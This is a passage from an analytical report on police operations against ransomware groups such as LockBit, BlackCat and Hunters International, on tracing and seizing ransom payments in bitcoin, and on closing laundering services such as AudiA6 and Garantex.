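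The new group stored less in one place because its affiliates kept stolen files on their own servers and sent the group only a description of them, which the panel displayed to victims. Group-IB suggests this appealed to affiliates who feared that operators would cheat them. It also meant that police who seized the group's central server might not find the stolen files there.

In November 2024 the operators of Hunters International told affiliates they were closing because government action and world politics had made ransomware risky and unprofitable, but they changed their minds within weeks. In January 2025 they launched World Leaks, a service meant to steal data without encrypting it. Hunters International closed in July 2025 after attacking over 300 victims, and it offered them all free decryption software, according to SecurityWeek's *Hunters International Shuts Down, Offers Free Decryptors*.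 Rebecca Moody of the research company Comparitech doubted that this helped much, because most victims would already have restored their systems.

The security company Darktrace found encryption in one World Leaks attack. When the group only steals data, however, the FBI's method against Hive would be much less useful. Agents inside the panel could still warn victims and gather evidence, but they would have no decryption keys to hand out.

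## Taking over a group's site and discrediting its name: LockBit and BlackCat

In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) and its partners took over the leak site of LockBit, then the world's largest ransomware service. They rebuilt the site and spent a week publishing what they had found on the group's servers. The police wanted to ruin LockBit's reputation among criminals as well as its equipment. Two months earlier, the FBI had put an ordinary seizure notice, like the one on Hive's leak site, on the site of BlackCat, also called ALPHV, the second-largest group. BlackCat closed in March 2024. LockBit was still naming victims in September 2026, though far fewer than the leading groups.

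### Why a ransomware brand needs trust

An affiliate does most of the work on an attack before the victim pays, and he cannot sue an operator who cheats him. He depends on the operator to keep his identity secret, protect the panel and supply decryption keys that work. Access brokers who wait for their money take a similar risk. Victims have to believe that paying will bring back their files and keep stolen data private. According to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026), large groups invest in working decryption tools for this reason, while short-lived ones have little incentive to. A bug in the software used by Obscura, a smaller group, makes files over one gigabyte unrecoverable even if the victim pays.

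*Unveiling the Fallout*, a study by the security company Trend Micro of the weeks after the LockBit operation, contrasts ransomware services with loaders. Criminals return to a loader after a takedown if the software works. A ransomware service must also persuade affiliates that it is safe to come back, which is probably why such groups tend to return under new names.

LockBit's reputation was already suffering. Its public spokesman, LockBitSupp, whom prosecutors later identified as Dmitry Khoroshev, had recently been in a dispute with an access broker who accused him of underpaying. Two leading criminal forums, Exploit and XSS, had banned him, which also left him with fewer places to answer the police when they published their material.

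### A week of police announcements

The National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos* describes "three strikes" against LockBit: getting into its systems and copying the data, taking control, and locking the group out. LockBitSupp blamed the break-in on a flaw in PHP, the programming language his websites used. Police publications did not mention the flaw. Other criminals pointed out that it was more than six months old and that his replacement site still used PHP.

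On the evening of 19 February LockBit's sites stopped working, and an hour later they showed a police notice. The coalition seized 34 servers in eight countries, according to the Australian Federal Police's *International police operation takes down world’s most harmful ransomware criminals*. The police also took control of LockBit's panel, obtained its source code and took down 28 servers belonging to affiliates, according to the National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*. They also seized the machines that ran StealBit, LockBit's data-theft tool.

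The next day the leak site was back in its familiar layout. The police kept the countdown timers that LockBit had used to threaten victims with publication, but used them to announce indictments, arrests, technical reports and help for victims. They also published screenshots of the panel, including its list of affiliates and its negotiations. Affiliates who logged in found a personal message saying that the police had taken control and might be in touch. Most of the usernames on the list were common first names, which would not identify anyone to an outsider, but affiliates could not tell what else the police knew about them.

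One of the timers promised information about LockBitSupp, who had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. He doubled the reward, and Trend Micro thought this won him some support. When the timer ran out, the police gave no name and only hinted that he had been talking to them. This disappointed many criminals, but within an hour some on the messaging service Telegram were calling LockBit a snitch. The police took the site down at the end of the week. They brought it back in May, when they named Khoroshev, and again in October to announce more arrests, as Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* describes.

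Paul Foster, head of the NCA's cybercrime unit, explained the planning in Computer Weekly's *A landscape forever altered?* (2025). The agency chose to find the leader, seize the servers and make arrests in sequence, rather than concentrate on just one of these. It also chose to explain publicly what it had done.

### What the police revealed

The NCA had more than 1,000 decryption keys in February and over 2,500 by May. Unlike the FBI during the Hive infiltration, it no longer had secret access to protect, so it could advertise the keys on LockBit's site.

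It also announced that LockBit had kept the data of victims who had paid for its deletion. Some criminals said they were not surprised, since the data was still valuable. Coveware reports that the overall share of its clients who paid fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026, as victims grew more sensitive to what might go wrong after paying. The exposure of LockBit may have contributed to this drop, but other groups have since broken similar promises.

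The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (May 2024) gives more examples of LockBit's dishonesty. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBitSupp apologised, provided a free decryptor and said he had expelled the attacker for breaking the rules. But the affiliate stayed until the takedown, built another 127 attacks and collected several ransoms. This gave victims another reason to distrust the group, though other affiliates might not have minded the leniency. The NCA also found many cases in which victims had paid for decryptors that failed and got no help from LockBit.

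The earnings figures were the most discouraging for new recruits. Of the 194 affiliates, 75 never negotiated with a victim, and 39 negotiated but apparently received no ransom. Up to 114 affiliates (59 per cent) had therefore paid thousands to join and earned nothing, while exposing themselves to a police investigation. The other 80, whom LockBit needed most, had made money.

### The return of the leak site

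LockBit opened a new leak site at a new Tor address on 24 February, five days after the seizure. The first victim listed on it was the FBI, but the page contained a long statement by LockBitSupp and no FBI data. Some criminals suspected that the police were running this site as well.

LockBitSupp searched affiliates' records for infiltrators, removed affiliates who had never brought in a ransom and began asking new ones for a deposit. These precautions made it harder to join just when he needed recruits. One access broker offered to sell to anyone except LockBit, and another filed a complaint over money lost in the disruption.

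Trend Micro examined 95 victims that appeared on the new site. LockBit had attacked more than two-thirds of them before the takedown. Others had recently appeared on the sites of other groups, mostly BlackCat's. The entries arrived in batches, which suggests that one person, rather than many affiliates, was posting them. In the first three weeks, Trend Micro found only one small cluster of new attacks, aimed at South Korea, where one victim received a demand for just $2,800.

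### The leak of LockBit's own panel

In early May 2025 somebody who claimed to be from Prague hacked LockBit and published the database behind its new panel. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) analyses the records, which run from 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025. The panel had 75 users, 62 of whom LockBit had labelled "newbie". LockBit was selling access to a low-tier affiliate programme for $777. At least seven usernames matched those of affiliates from before Operation Cronos. Although police had already broken into its servers, LockBit stored all users' passwords unencrypted, and some were as simple as "Lockbit123".

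The database contained 208 negotiation chats, though in many of them the victim never replied. Bitcoin addresses given in the chats had received 6.8 bitcoins, or about $700,000 at the study's exchange rate. Three of the operator's own addresses had received another 4.3 bitcoins from senders the researchers could not link to a chat. If that money was the operator's usual 20 per cent share of other ransoms, the ransoms came to about 28 bitcoins in total, or $2.9 million. The real total may be higher, because some affiliates offered discounts for payment in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace.

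Even $2.9 million is a small sum for LockBit. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) puts its ransoms from 2020 to 2024 at more than $500 million, an average of about $45 million for a period of the same length. But the group could still attract affiliates. In one chat, a victim of the rival group RansomHub was confused to find himself negotiating with LockBit. The affiliate explained that he had changed groups and brought the victim's data with him.

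### LockBit 5.0

LockBit listed no new victims for several months after May 2025, according to Red Hot Cyber. The timing suggests that the unknown hacker contributed to this pause.

LockBit launched version 5.0 of its software in September 2025. Check Point found at least a dozen victims of LockBit-branded attacks that month. Infosecurity Magazine's *New LockBit Ransomware Victims Identified by Security Researchers* (2025) notes that half of these attacks used the leaked version 3.0, so criminals outside the group may have carried them out.

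In the first quarter of 2026, LockBit claimed 163 victims, twice as many as in the previous quarter and the fourth-highest total of any group. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) counted 26 and 33 LockBit claims in two consecutive weeks of June, but only four to ten a week from early August. CYFIRMA's *Tracking Ransomware* (2026) attributes 18 victims to LockBit in August and 150 to Qilin.

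LockBit has also changed where it attacks. Americans used to make up more than half of its listed victims, but in early 2026 they made up 21 per cent. Check Point suspects the group is avoiding countries that pursue it, though LockBit may simply have recruited affiliates from other places. The group also has a financial reason to avoid Americans. Arete, a company that responds to ransomware attacks, expects US sanctions on Khoroshev to discourage victims from paying anyone who uses the LockBit name.

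### Collapse or survival

| Measure | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to LockBit | Down 79 per cent in the second half of 2024 | Covers only payments that analysts can link to the group |
| Affiliates | 194 up to February 2024, 69 active by May | The first number may include people who had already left |
| Attacks in the UK | Monthly average down 73 per cent by May 2024 | Covers one country, and many victims do not report attacks |
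| Leak-site victims, late February to mid-May | 268 in 2023, 154 in 2024 | At least 48 of the 154 were old |
| Share of all groups' leak-site victims | 20 to 30 per cent before the takedown, 8 per cent in early 2026 | Groups can invent or repeat victims |

The payment figure is from Chainalysis, as reported in TechRepublic's *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024*. The NCA, which supplied the figures for affiliates and British attacks, was assessing its own operation. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* (2024) compared the leak-site claims. Excluding known duplicates, the claims fell by 60 per cent rather than 43 per cent.

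Most of the evidence that LockBit collapsed concerns money, people and reported attacks, while the evidence that it survived comes largely from a website it controls. Tim Mitchell of the security company Secureworks also told Computer Weekly that groups list victims who have not paid, so a long list can be a sign that few victims are paying. The payment figure therefore deserves the most weight, and it shows that LockBit lost most of its income in 2024.

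LockBit still kept attacking, however. In February 2025 Foster said Britain had had no known LockBit attack for over four months, but in the same article Greg Linares of the security company Huntress said his firm was still seeing the group in government and hospital networks. These statements could both be true if LockBit had become much smaller and moved elsewhere. The growth in its claims in early 2026 probably reflects a real but partial recovery.

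It is harder to say how much of the decline came from lost trust. LockBit had a working site again within five days, yet its income fell in the second half of 2024, so losing the servers cannot fully explain the decline. But Britain, the United States and Australia had sanctioned Khoroshev by then, and some victims may have refused to pay because of the sanctions, whether or not they trusted LockBit.

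### The contest for BlackCat's address

The FBI's operation against BlackCat began much like the one against Hive. Agents spent months inside the group's systems, collected decryption keys and offered help to 500 victims. The FBI estimated that this saved them $68 million in ransom demands, or $136,000 each. Arete's *Law Enforcement Actions Leave ALPHV/BlackCat Scrambling to Salvage Operations* calls the estimate low, because the group's average opening demand in Arete's own cases was $2.28 million. It adds that many of the 500 may already have paid or recovered without a key.

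BlackCat's leak site went offline on 7 December 2023 for more than 30 hours. It returned without the data of earlier victims, and the group added three new victims. On 19 December the FBI replaced the page with a seizure notice and a link for sending tips. Shortly afterwards the operators put up their own page announcing that they had "unseized" the site.

They could do this because they apparently still had the site's private key after losing the original servers. As in the REvil case, both sides could redirect the address and undo each other's changes. LockBit avoided such a contest by opening new addresses, and the police could reuse its old ones for months.

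The exchange made the FBI's control look incomplete and gave BlackCat a chance to appear defiant. The operators dropped all their rules about victims except the ban on attacking Russia and other former Soviet countries, and expressly allowed attacks on hospitals and nuclear power plants. They also raised the affiliates' share to 90 per cent and said they would no longer give victims discounts.

BlackCat still lost business after the takedown, with Intel 471 counting 63 victims on its site in the next 75 days, down from 89 in the 75 days before. LockBit invited BlackCat's affiliates to join it, and 20 people registered there in December, about twice the usual monthly number. Some may have come from BlackCat. Two months later, the police published LockBit's list of affiliates.

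### Change Healthcare and the exit scam

In February 2024 a BlackCat affiliate known as notchy attacked Change Healthcare, a US health technology company owned by UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth paid a ransom. BlackCat's operators then apparently carried out an exit scam, closing the business and keeping notchy's share of the ransom. By early April notchy had reportedly joined RansomHub. The data UnitedHealth had paid to protect leaked anyway, according to cryptonewz (2025).

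BlackCat disappeared within three months of an ordinary seizure, while LockBit survived a long campaign against its reputation. This fits poorly with Trend Micro's view that attacking a group's business model works better than a purely technical takedown. But the difference may have had more to do with the operators, since BlackCat's could leave with a large payment and LockBitSupp chose to stay and defend his brand. BlackCat's closure was also a poor result for UnitedHealth, and it left notchy free to work for another group.

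### Did the takedown provoke the attack?

BlackCat's operators lifted the hospital rule in response to the FBI's operation. The higher share also gave affiliates more reason to attack large organisations of every kind. About two months later, an affiliate attacked a company that much of American healthcare depended on.

It is less clear that the takedown caused the attack on Change Healthcare. The company was not a hospital, so the old rule might not have protected it. Affiliates choose most targets themselves, and LockBit's treatment of the man who attacked a children's hospital shows that a group may not enforce such rules. If the FBI had shut BlackCat down completely in December, notchy could have joined another service then, as he did in April. The takedown probably made BlackCat more dangerous to healthcare while reducing the number of victims it attacked.

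The case that it contributed to the exit scam is stronger. Intel 471 considers it almost certain that lost revenue and a damaged image influenced the operators' decision to leave. Operators have less reason to pay their affiliates when they no longer expect years of further business. Damaging trust in a group can therefore also harm victims who have already paid it.

LockBit also threatened revenge after its takedown. LockBitSupp said he would attack governments more often and asked for access to their networks. His new site listed a disproportionate number of victims from countries that had taken part in the operation, but many of those entries were old. By early 2026, American victims made up a much smaller proportion of the group's listings than before. The threats are therefore weak evidence of what the group went on to do.

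## Tracing a ransom payment and seizing it

After a victim pays a ransom, investigators can often follow the coins from one address to the next, but seizing them is harder because no bank or company can reverse a Bitcoin payment. In 2021 the FBI traced and recovered most of the bitcoins that Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, had paid after an attack by a DarkSide affiliate. Other recoveries have been small compared with what ransomware groups earn.

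### How analysts group addresses

A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers share and check. Bitcoin's blockchain gets a new batch about every ten minutes, and anyone can look up the transactions online. Each transaction shows the sending and receiving addresses and the amounts, but no names. One person can use thousands of addresses, so analysts try to work out which ones have the same owner, a process they call clustering.

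The method with the most academic support groups addresses that spend coins in the same transaction. A Bitcoin transaction can draw on several addresses, and each needs its own private key. People rarely share these keys, so analysts assume that one owner controls all the sending addresses. If addresses A and B fund one transaction, and B and C fund another, analysts put all three in the same cluster. In the Colonial case, a public online tool grouped an address holding most of the ransom with at least 23 others.

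The assumption fails when strangers deliberately combine their payments in one transaction, as some privacy services allow. Applying it to even one such transaction can merge all the addresses of two unrelated people into one cluster. Exchanges pool their customers' coins, so an analyst may correctly identify a cluster as belonging to an exchange and still not know which customer's money is in it.

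Analysts also look for change, the part of a transaction that returns to the sender. A Bitcoin transaction spends the full contents of whatever it draws on, so any amount the sender doesn't want to pay out has to come back. On 9 May 2021, for example, whoever held Colonial's coins spent 63.75 bitcoins, sending 63.70 to a new address and getting about 0.05 back at the old one. That change was easy to identify because it returned to the old address. But many wallets send change to a new address, so the analyst has to guess which of two unfamiliar addresses belongs to the sender. If the guess is wrong, the analyst attributes a stranger's address to the suspect and mistakes the stranger's later spending for the suspect's.

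Some services also transact in recognisable patterns. US magistrate judge Zia Faruqui's *In re Search Multiple Email Accounts Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2021) gives the example of equal payments arriving at regular intervals. However, unrelated people can also produce similar patterns. For example, the different recruits who paid LockBit's joining fee all sent $777.

Chainalysis keeps its exact rules for recognising such habits confidential. According to a court opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the rules include the behaviour that would make the company leave an address out of a cluster, and criminals could copy that behaviour to avoid detection. This is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy also makes the rules harder for outsiders to test.

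Analysts need information beyond clustering to identify who controls a group of addresses. They get names from exchanges, court documents and leaked data, and they can send a service a small payment to see which addresses it uses. Victims often supply the first address to trace. Colonial, for example, gave the FBI the payment address on the day it paid. The names analysts attach to addresses can be wrong, because labels go out of date and criminals can open exchange accounts in other people's names.

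### How courts have treated the evidence

Faruqui's ruling concerned a 2016 theft from an exchange. The government wanted to search several email accounts, and its case rested largely on clustering. Faruqui asked whether the software was reliable and then granted the warrant. He wrote that clustering "un-mixes, un-tumbles, and de-anonymizes" transactions. That claim is too strong, since each method depends on assumptions that can fail.

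A warrant requires only probable cause. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* points out that expert evidence at trial must meet a different standard, under which the judge considers whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong and whether other experts accept it.

Prosecutors relied on clustering in their case against Roman Sterlingov, whom they accused of running a mixer called Bitcoin Fog. They used Reactor, a Chainalysis program, to link more than 900,000 addresses to the service. According to Fortune (2024), Sterlingov's lawyers called the software "junk science". Their expert Jonelle Still, who worked for the rival company CipherTrace, argued that outsiders could not verify Chainalysis's conclusions and that no standards body supervised such companies.

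Judge Randolph Moss nevertheless allowed the evidence in February 2024. Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) sets out his reasons. Undercover agents had sent money through Bitcoin Fog, and Reactor identified the addresses correctly. An FBI analyst traced the payments by hand and confirmed those results. A competitor's software produced similar but not identical clusters. The analyst also testified that exchanges' records regularly matched Reactor's labels.

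The most precise accuracy figure, 99.9146 per cent, came from a cooperating defendant's review of a set of clustered addresses. At that rate, about 770 of the 900,000 Bitcoin Fog addresses would be wrong. But the rate may not apply to other services, and errors may come in groups, since one bad link can bring in many addresses. It also doesn't measure how many addresses Reactor missed. A Chainalysis witness said that the program is cautious and tends to miss addresses rather than add wrong ones. That is better for seizures, because police may recover less money but are less likely to freeze a stranger's coins.

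Chainalysis had not compiled an overall error rate, and nobody had peer-reviewed Reactor itself. Moss accepted it partly because academics had examined the underlying techniques and because the defence could challenge the results at trial. He also noted that prosecutors had other evidence, including forum posts and material found in Sterlingov's possession. A jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The case makes clustering easier to use in American trials, but it doesn't establish that clustering alone would be enough.

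### Three ways to take the coins

Finding the coins doesn't give investigators the ability to move them. Police can get control by obtaining the private key, ordering a company that holds the coins to surrender them, or, for some tokens, having the issuer freeze them.

Police need the key to seize coins that a suspect keeps in a personal wallet. Faruqui compares coins in such a wallet to cash in a safe at home. Investigators might find the key on a seized computer, on a server or on a piece of paper, or the suspect might give it up. But a key is easier to copy than cash, and a suspect who still has a copy can spend the coins until police send them to an address of their own. The suspect may notice that transfer because it appears on the public blockchain.

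A custodial exchange holds coins for its customers much as a bank holds money, and it keeps records about them. *What To Do Against Ransomware*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, describes how an exchange can block a wallet's transactions at the request of police, so that the criminal can't reach the money. Police usually need a further court order to take the money permanently. In a case against the ransomware group NetWalker, US agents asked for a warrant covering everything in one account at the exchange Binance, identifying the account by its user number and email address. This method works only if the exchange cooperates and the coins are still in the account.

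The issuers of some stablecoins can freeze tokens even in a personal wallet. In one warrant application, the U.S. Department of Justice sought "the equivalent value" of the dollar stablecoin USDT held at a list of addresses. Police cannot use this method against most ransoms because they are paid in bitcoin, which has no issuer.

### The Colonial Pipeline ransom

Colonial paid 75 bitcoins on 8 May 2021. The coins passed through two more addresses that day and then split. About 11.25 bitcoins, or 15 per cent, went to one address and 63.75, or 85 per cent, to another. The next day the holder of the larger share moved 63.7 bitcoins to a new address, in a transaction that returned 0.05 as change.

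On 27 May somebody combined the 63.7 bitcoins with others from the same wallet and sent all 69.6 to one address. It is not publicly known who did this, but it may have been the FBI, which would have wanted the coins at an address nobody else could use. By 7 June the FBI had that address's private key, and a judge in California authorised the seizure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency* announced the recovery of only the 63.7 bitcoins that agents had traced to Colonial.

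Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Krebs on Security (2021) that the FBI seemed to have taken only the affiliate's share of the ransom. The blockchain analysis company Elliptic reached the same conclusion. The split supports this, because affiliates typically receive 85 per cent of a ransom and the FBI recovered almost all of that share.

The seizure recovered a much larger share of Colonial's ransom measured in bitcoins than in dollars because, as Courthouse News explains, the price of bitcoin had dropped sharply since the payment.

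| | Paid, 8 May | Recovered, 7 June | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoins | 75 | 63.7 | −15% |
| Approximate price of one bitcoin | $57,300 | $36,100 | −37% |
| Value | $4.3 million | $2.3 million | −47% |

The FBI has not explained how it got the key. It kept the details secret to protect its methods for later investigations, according to ISACA's *Did the FBI Hack Bitcoin*. The warrant described the coins as located in the Northern District of California, and Motherboard's *How Did the Feds Seize the Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Bitcoins* suggests that agents may have served an earlier warrant on a company there. But an FBI affidavit said the bureau was holding the key in that district, so the location may only show where agents kept the key. Without knowing the method, outsiders can't tell whether the FBI could easily repeat it or had been lucky.

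The authorities evidently could not seize the rest of Colonial's ransom, although the FBI's deputy director, Paul Abbate, said on the day of the seizure that criminals could not hide money anywhere beyond the bureau's reach. Elliptic identified the wallet in which DarkSide's operator kept his share, including about 11.3 bitcoins from Colonial. The coins stayed there for more than five months, and anyone could have watched the wallet during that time. CoinDesk (2021) reported that somebody moved the operator's funds, by then worth nearly $7 million, on 21 October.

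### Other recoveries

Maastricht University in the Netherlands made a profit in euros on a ransom it paid, a rare case in which a rise in the price of bitcoin benefited the victim. The university paid about €200,000 in bitcoin after an attack in December 2019. Dutch investigators traced part of the money to a money launderer in Ukraine and had the wallet frozen in 2020, when it held coins worth about €40,000. By 2022 those coins were worth about €500,000, and the Dutch authorities arranged to return them. Most of the coins the university paid were never recovered. American law lets the government take any increase in the value of seized property, so criminals there can't claim the gain.

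In November 2021 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized $6.1 million from Yevgeniy Polyanin, a Russian whom it accused of being a REvil affiliate. Polyanin remained free. A suspect in a safe haven can still lose money if police obtain the private key to his wallet or if he uses an exchange that complies with requests from foreign authorities.

The July 2025 operation against the group BlackSuit seized four servers, nine domains and more than $1 million in cryptocurrency. BlackSuit and its predecessor, Royal, had collected over $370 million, so the seized cryptocurrency was about 0.3 per cent of their income. Flores Bustamante (2025), in *Law Enforcement Strikes BlackSuit (Royal) Ransomware, Seizing Funds and Infrastructure*, argues that each recovery makes it harder for criminals to reinvest. Smith (2025), in *Hit ‘Em Where it Hurts*, describes how groups spend old ransoms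 on servers and other services for their next attacks. But losing 0.3 per cent of past income would hardly prevent that, unless the group had already spent nearly everything else. Flores Bustamante also notes reports that BlackSuit had begun to rebrand as Chaos.

The recoveries from Colonial's attackers, Polyanin, BlackSuit and the Maastricht launderer add up to about $10 million, less than 1 per cent of what victims paid in 2023 alone. This total excludes other seizures, which would have to add another $100 million to bring it to a tenth of that year's payments. It also excludes money taken from launderers who also served other criminals, such as the roughly $46 million in bitcoin that authorities seized from the mixer ChipMixer in 2023.

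Governments can seize much larger amounts of cryptocurrency. Faruqui cites $1.2 billion seized by the US tax agency alone in the 2021 fiscal year, across all kinds of cases. Seizure can therefore work, even though the recovery rate for ransoms is low. Ransomware criminals often live where police can't search their homes for keys, and they can move a payment within minutes.

### Following LockBit's money

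The 2025 leak of LockBit's panel gave researchers a list of the operator's own addresses, which people tracing a ransom rarely have. Castaño and colleagues compared the list with the whole Bitcoin blockchain up to 31 May 2025. Only 19 of its 59,975 addresses had ever received money. The researchers also found 25 different addresses in the negotiation chats, 19 of which had received money. From each of these funded chat addresses, they followed payments two transactions backwards and forwards.

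Most payments came from a single address. For six of the chat addresses, the sender was a known exchange, perhaps because the victim had bought bitcoins there to pay the ransom. From 16 of the 19 chat addresses, LockBit then sent 19 to 20 per cent of the money, which matches the operator's usual share, to one of the operator's listed addresses, a different one each time. These transfers came to about 0.67 bitcoins, which implies that LockBit split about 3.4 bitcoins in this way, only about half of the 6.8 bitcoins that the chat addresses had received.

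In 11 cases, the other 80 per cent returned to the chat address as change, and later transactions took out all or nearly all of it. In six others it went straight to a new address. The researchers mention three more cases that fit neither description, which makes 20 cases instead of 19, so at least one of these counts must be slightly wrong.

Much of the affiliates' share seems to have ended up at exchanges. In seven of the 11 cases with returned change, the coins merged with many other people's and arrived at one of two exchange addresses. Together these addresses had received almost 500,000 bitcoins, nearly all unrelated to the ransoms in the chats. An analyst who treated the two addresses as LockBit's would overestimate its income enormously. Another 1.8 bitcoins, more than a quarter of the ransom money, went quickly from addresses in the group of six to three exchanges.

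Once an exchange has pooled a deposit, the blockchain can't show which customer owned it. The exchange's records may show this, and a court can order the company to provide them and freeze the account. Police may have little time to act. In four cases LockBit moved the remaining money immediately after setting aside the operator's share, while in others it waited up to about a week. A victim who reports the payment address on the first day gives investigators a better chance of warning the exchange before the affiliate withdraws the money.

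## Closing the services that launder ransoms

Ransomware groups can pay for servers in cryptocurrency, but few landlords or car dealers accept it. To live on their earnings, the criminals need someone to exchange the coins for roubles, dollars or euros. Anyone who exchanges millions of dollars' worth needs a bank account or a lot of cash, and customers who want to buy the coins. Few businesses have all this and are willing to serve criminals, so closing one could affect many groups at once.

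There is only indirect evidence of how concentrated ransom laundering is among these services. *Grinex Emerges as Likely Garantex Rebrand*, by TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis, links 85 per cent of the cryptocurrency flowing to sanctioned entities and countries in 2024 to two exchanges, Garantex in Moscow and Nobitex in Iran. But this figure excludes unsanctioned services, and much of the money had nothing to do with ransomware. The leaked LockBit records also suggest concentration, since the affiliates' coins often ended up at the same two exchange addresses. Neither source gives the share of all ransoms that the largest services handle.

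### Mixers, exchanges and brokers

Mixers pay their customers in other coins, minus a fee, so customers still need an exchange to get ordinary money. A mixer's operator has to match each deposit with a payout, and so knows the connection between them, which the blockchain doesn't show. Wu and Bear (2026), in *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, point out that users of early Bitcoin mixers had to trust the operator, who could keep logs or cooperate with the authorities. Police who seize a mixer's server may find those logs.

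Licensing is hard to apply to mixers because a mixer that checked passports would lose the customers who most want to stay anonymous. Smith still wants all mixers to identify their customers, but governments have mostly used other methods. American prosecutors charged the operator of Bitcoin Fog, US and German authorities seized ChipMixer's servers in 2023, and the US Treasury sanctioned the mixer Sinbad the same year. Chainalysis thought the Sinbad sanctions and other government action had probably helped reduce the amount criminals sent to mixers in 2023. According to Smith, ransomware groups now have fewer mixers to choose from.

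A licensed exchange has to check its customers' identity documents, and it records their deposits, withdrawals and often bank details. Even an exchange that protects criminals may keep such files. American prosecutors say that Garantex told Russian police it had not verified an account, although it had the owner's identity documents on file.

Licensing works on exchanges that want to do business legally, because they can lose their licence if they ignore suspicious deposits or court orders. Governments can sanction the others, charge their owners and seize their websites. The FBI arrested the founder of Bitzlato, a Hong Kong-registered exchange, in Miami. According to the Justice Department, he had described its customers as "known crooks".

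The US government often uses several of these methods together. In September 2024 the Treasury sanctioned an alleged Russian hacker and Cryptex, an exchange registered in St Vincent and the Grenadines but operating in Russia (Hussein, 2024, *Cryptocurrency exchange network accused of helping Russia hit with sanctions*). The Justice Department's *Two Russian nationals charged in connection with operating billion-dollar money laundering services* describes criminal charges and the seizure of three exchanges' websites.

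An over-the-counter broker buys coins directly from a customer at an agreed price. The broker may keep little more than chat messages as records and may have no server worth seizing. But brokers have to sell the coins they buy, and many sell them through an exchange. One service, CryptoMax, offered anonymous swaps without registration and traded through an account at Garantex. The account belonged to Aleksandr Mira Serda, one of Garantex's owners, and received tens of millions of dollars. Anyone with a copy of Garantex's database could see CryptoMax's trades there, though probably not the names of its customers.

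*Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*, a paper by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, describes similar brokers who work with Russian-linked exchanges and often share infrastructure with them. Closing an exchange can therefore hurt its brokers too. Police can also pursue brokers and couriers directly. In 2024 Britain's NCA announced Operation Destabilise, which disrupted a Russian laundering network that handled billions of dollars. The ransomware group Ryuk had used the network in 2021 to launder more than $2.3 million in suspected ransoms.

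### AudiA6

AudiA6 advertised itself on criminal forums as a mixer but relied on accounts at ordinary exchanges. Customers arranged a trade by private message, sent their coins to the group's wallets and received other coins within about an hour. The operators kept 3 to 10 per cent, according to Eurojust's *Cryptocurrency money laundering site shut down thanks to coordinated investigation* (2026), a statement by the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors.

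American agents tested AudiA6 six times between December 2022 and May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly feds charge two with running a cryptocurrency money laundering scheme* (2026). In April 2026 one agent asked whether the service would accept stolen bitcoin. The person running the exchange replied "don't care" and laundered about $5,000 for a fee of about $300. Such tests gave prosecutors evidence that the operators knew they were laundering criminal money, and gave investigators known payments to trace.

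The group had opened thousands of exchange accounts using stolen or purchased identities. Investigators found more than 6,000 identity-check records linked to these accounts, so exchanges had checked many of the account holders but recorded the wrong people. Investigators could still use the exchanges' records to trace transactions that AudiA6 had promised to make untraceable. The group had also registered some accounts with email addresses at domains it controlled. Police published 19 of these domains so that exchanges could look for other accounts.

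Polish police arrested a Ukrainian member of the laundering operation in September 2025 and searched his devices, which helped them identify others. On 10 June 2026 Georgian authorities arrested two alleged administrators, a Ukrainian and a Russian living in Batumi. Police in several countries seized more than 30 servers and took down 25 domains. They also put up a seizure notice in place of AudiA6's websites and those of a criminal forum that the same people allegedly ran. American prosecutors said they would seek the two men's extradition. FDIC OIG's *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline* (2026), which reproduces Europol's statement, reports that Europol had linked AudiA6 to more than 15 investigations of ransomware and large cryptocurrency thefts.

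Eurojust suspects the service of laundering more than €336 million in criminal cryptocurrency between 2022 and 2025. The IRS's *Two charged in connection with cryptocurrency money laundering service* (2026) puts deposits since 2021 at $389.7 million, or about 10,333 bitcoins. Only about 393 of those bitcoins, worth $19.2 million at the time, came directly from known criminal sources, including drug markets as well as ransomware groups. More criminal money arrived indirectly. The service advertised to thieves, so it probably had few honest customers, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of the €336 million came from ransoms.

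The authorities froze €692,000 in cryptocurrency and seized another €86,000, together about $900,000. This is 0.2 per cent of the €336 million, mainly because AudiA6 held customers' money so briefly. It processed an average of €230,000 a day, or less than €10,000 an hour. If it returned each deposit within an hour, it would typically have held less than €10,000 of customers' money at a time. Most of what the authorities froze or seized was therefore probably the group's own money, either earnings or coins kept for payouts.

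The frozen and seized cryptocurrency is better compared with the operators' profits, which prosecutors put at $10 million or more. It came to at most 9 per cent of that. Georgian authorities also seized over 80 vehicles and several properties but gave no value for them, so the share of profits recovered could be much higher. The small amount of cryptocurrency is therefore weak evidence that the operation failed. But it does show that closing a launderer is a poor way to get victims' money back, since most of the coins have already returned to the customers.

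### Garantex and its successor

Garantex opened in 2019 and processed at least $96 billion over the next six years, according to the Justice Department's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*. Hundreds of millions of dollars of this came from crime. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Aleksej Besciokov* (2025), alleges that Garantex laundered proceeds from the ransomware groups Conti, Black Basta and Play.

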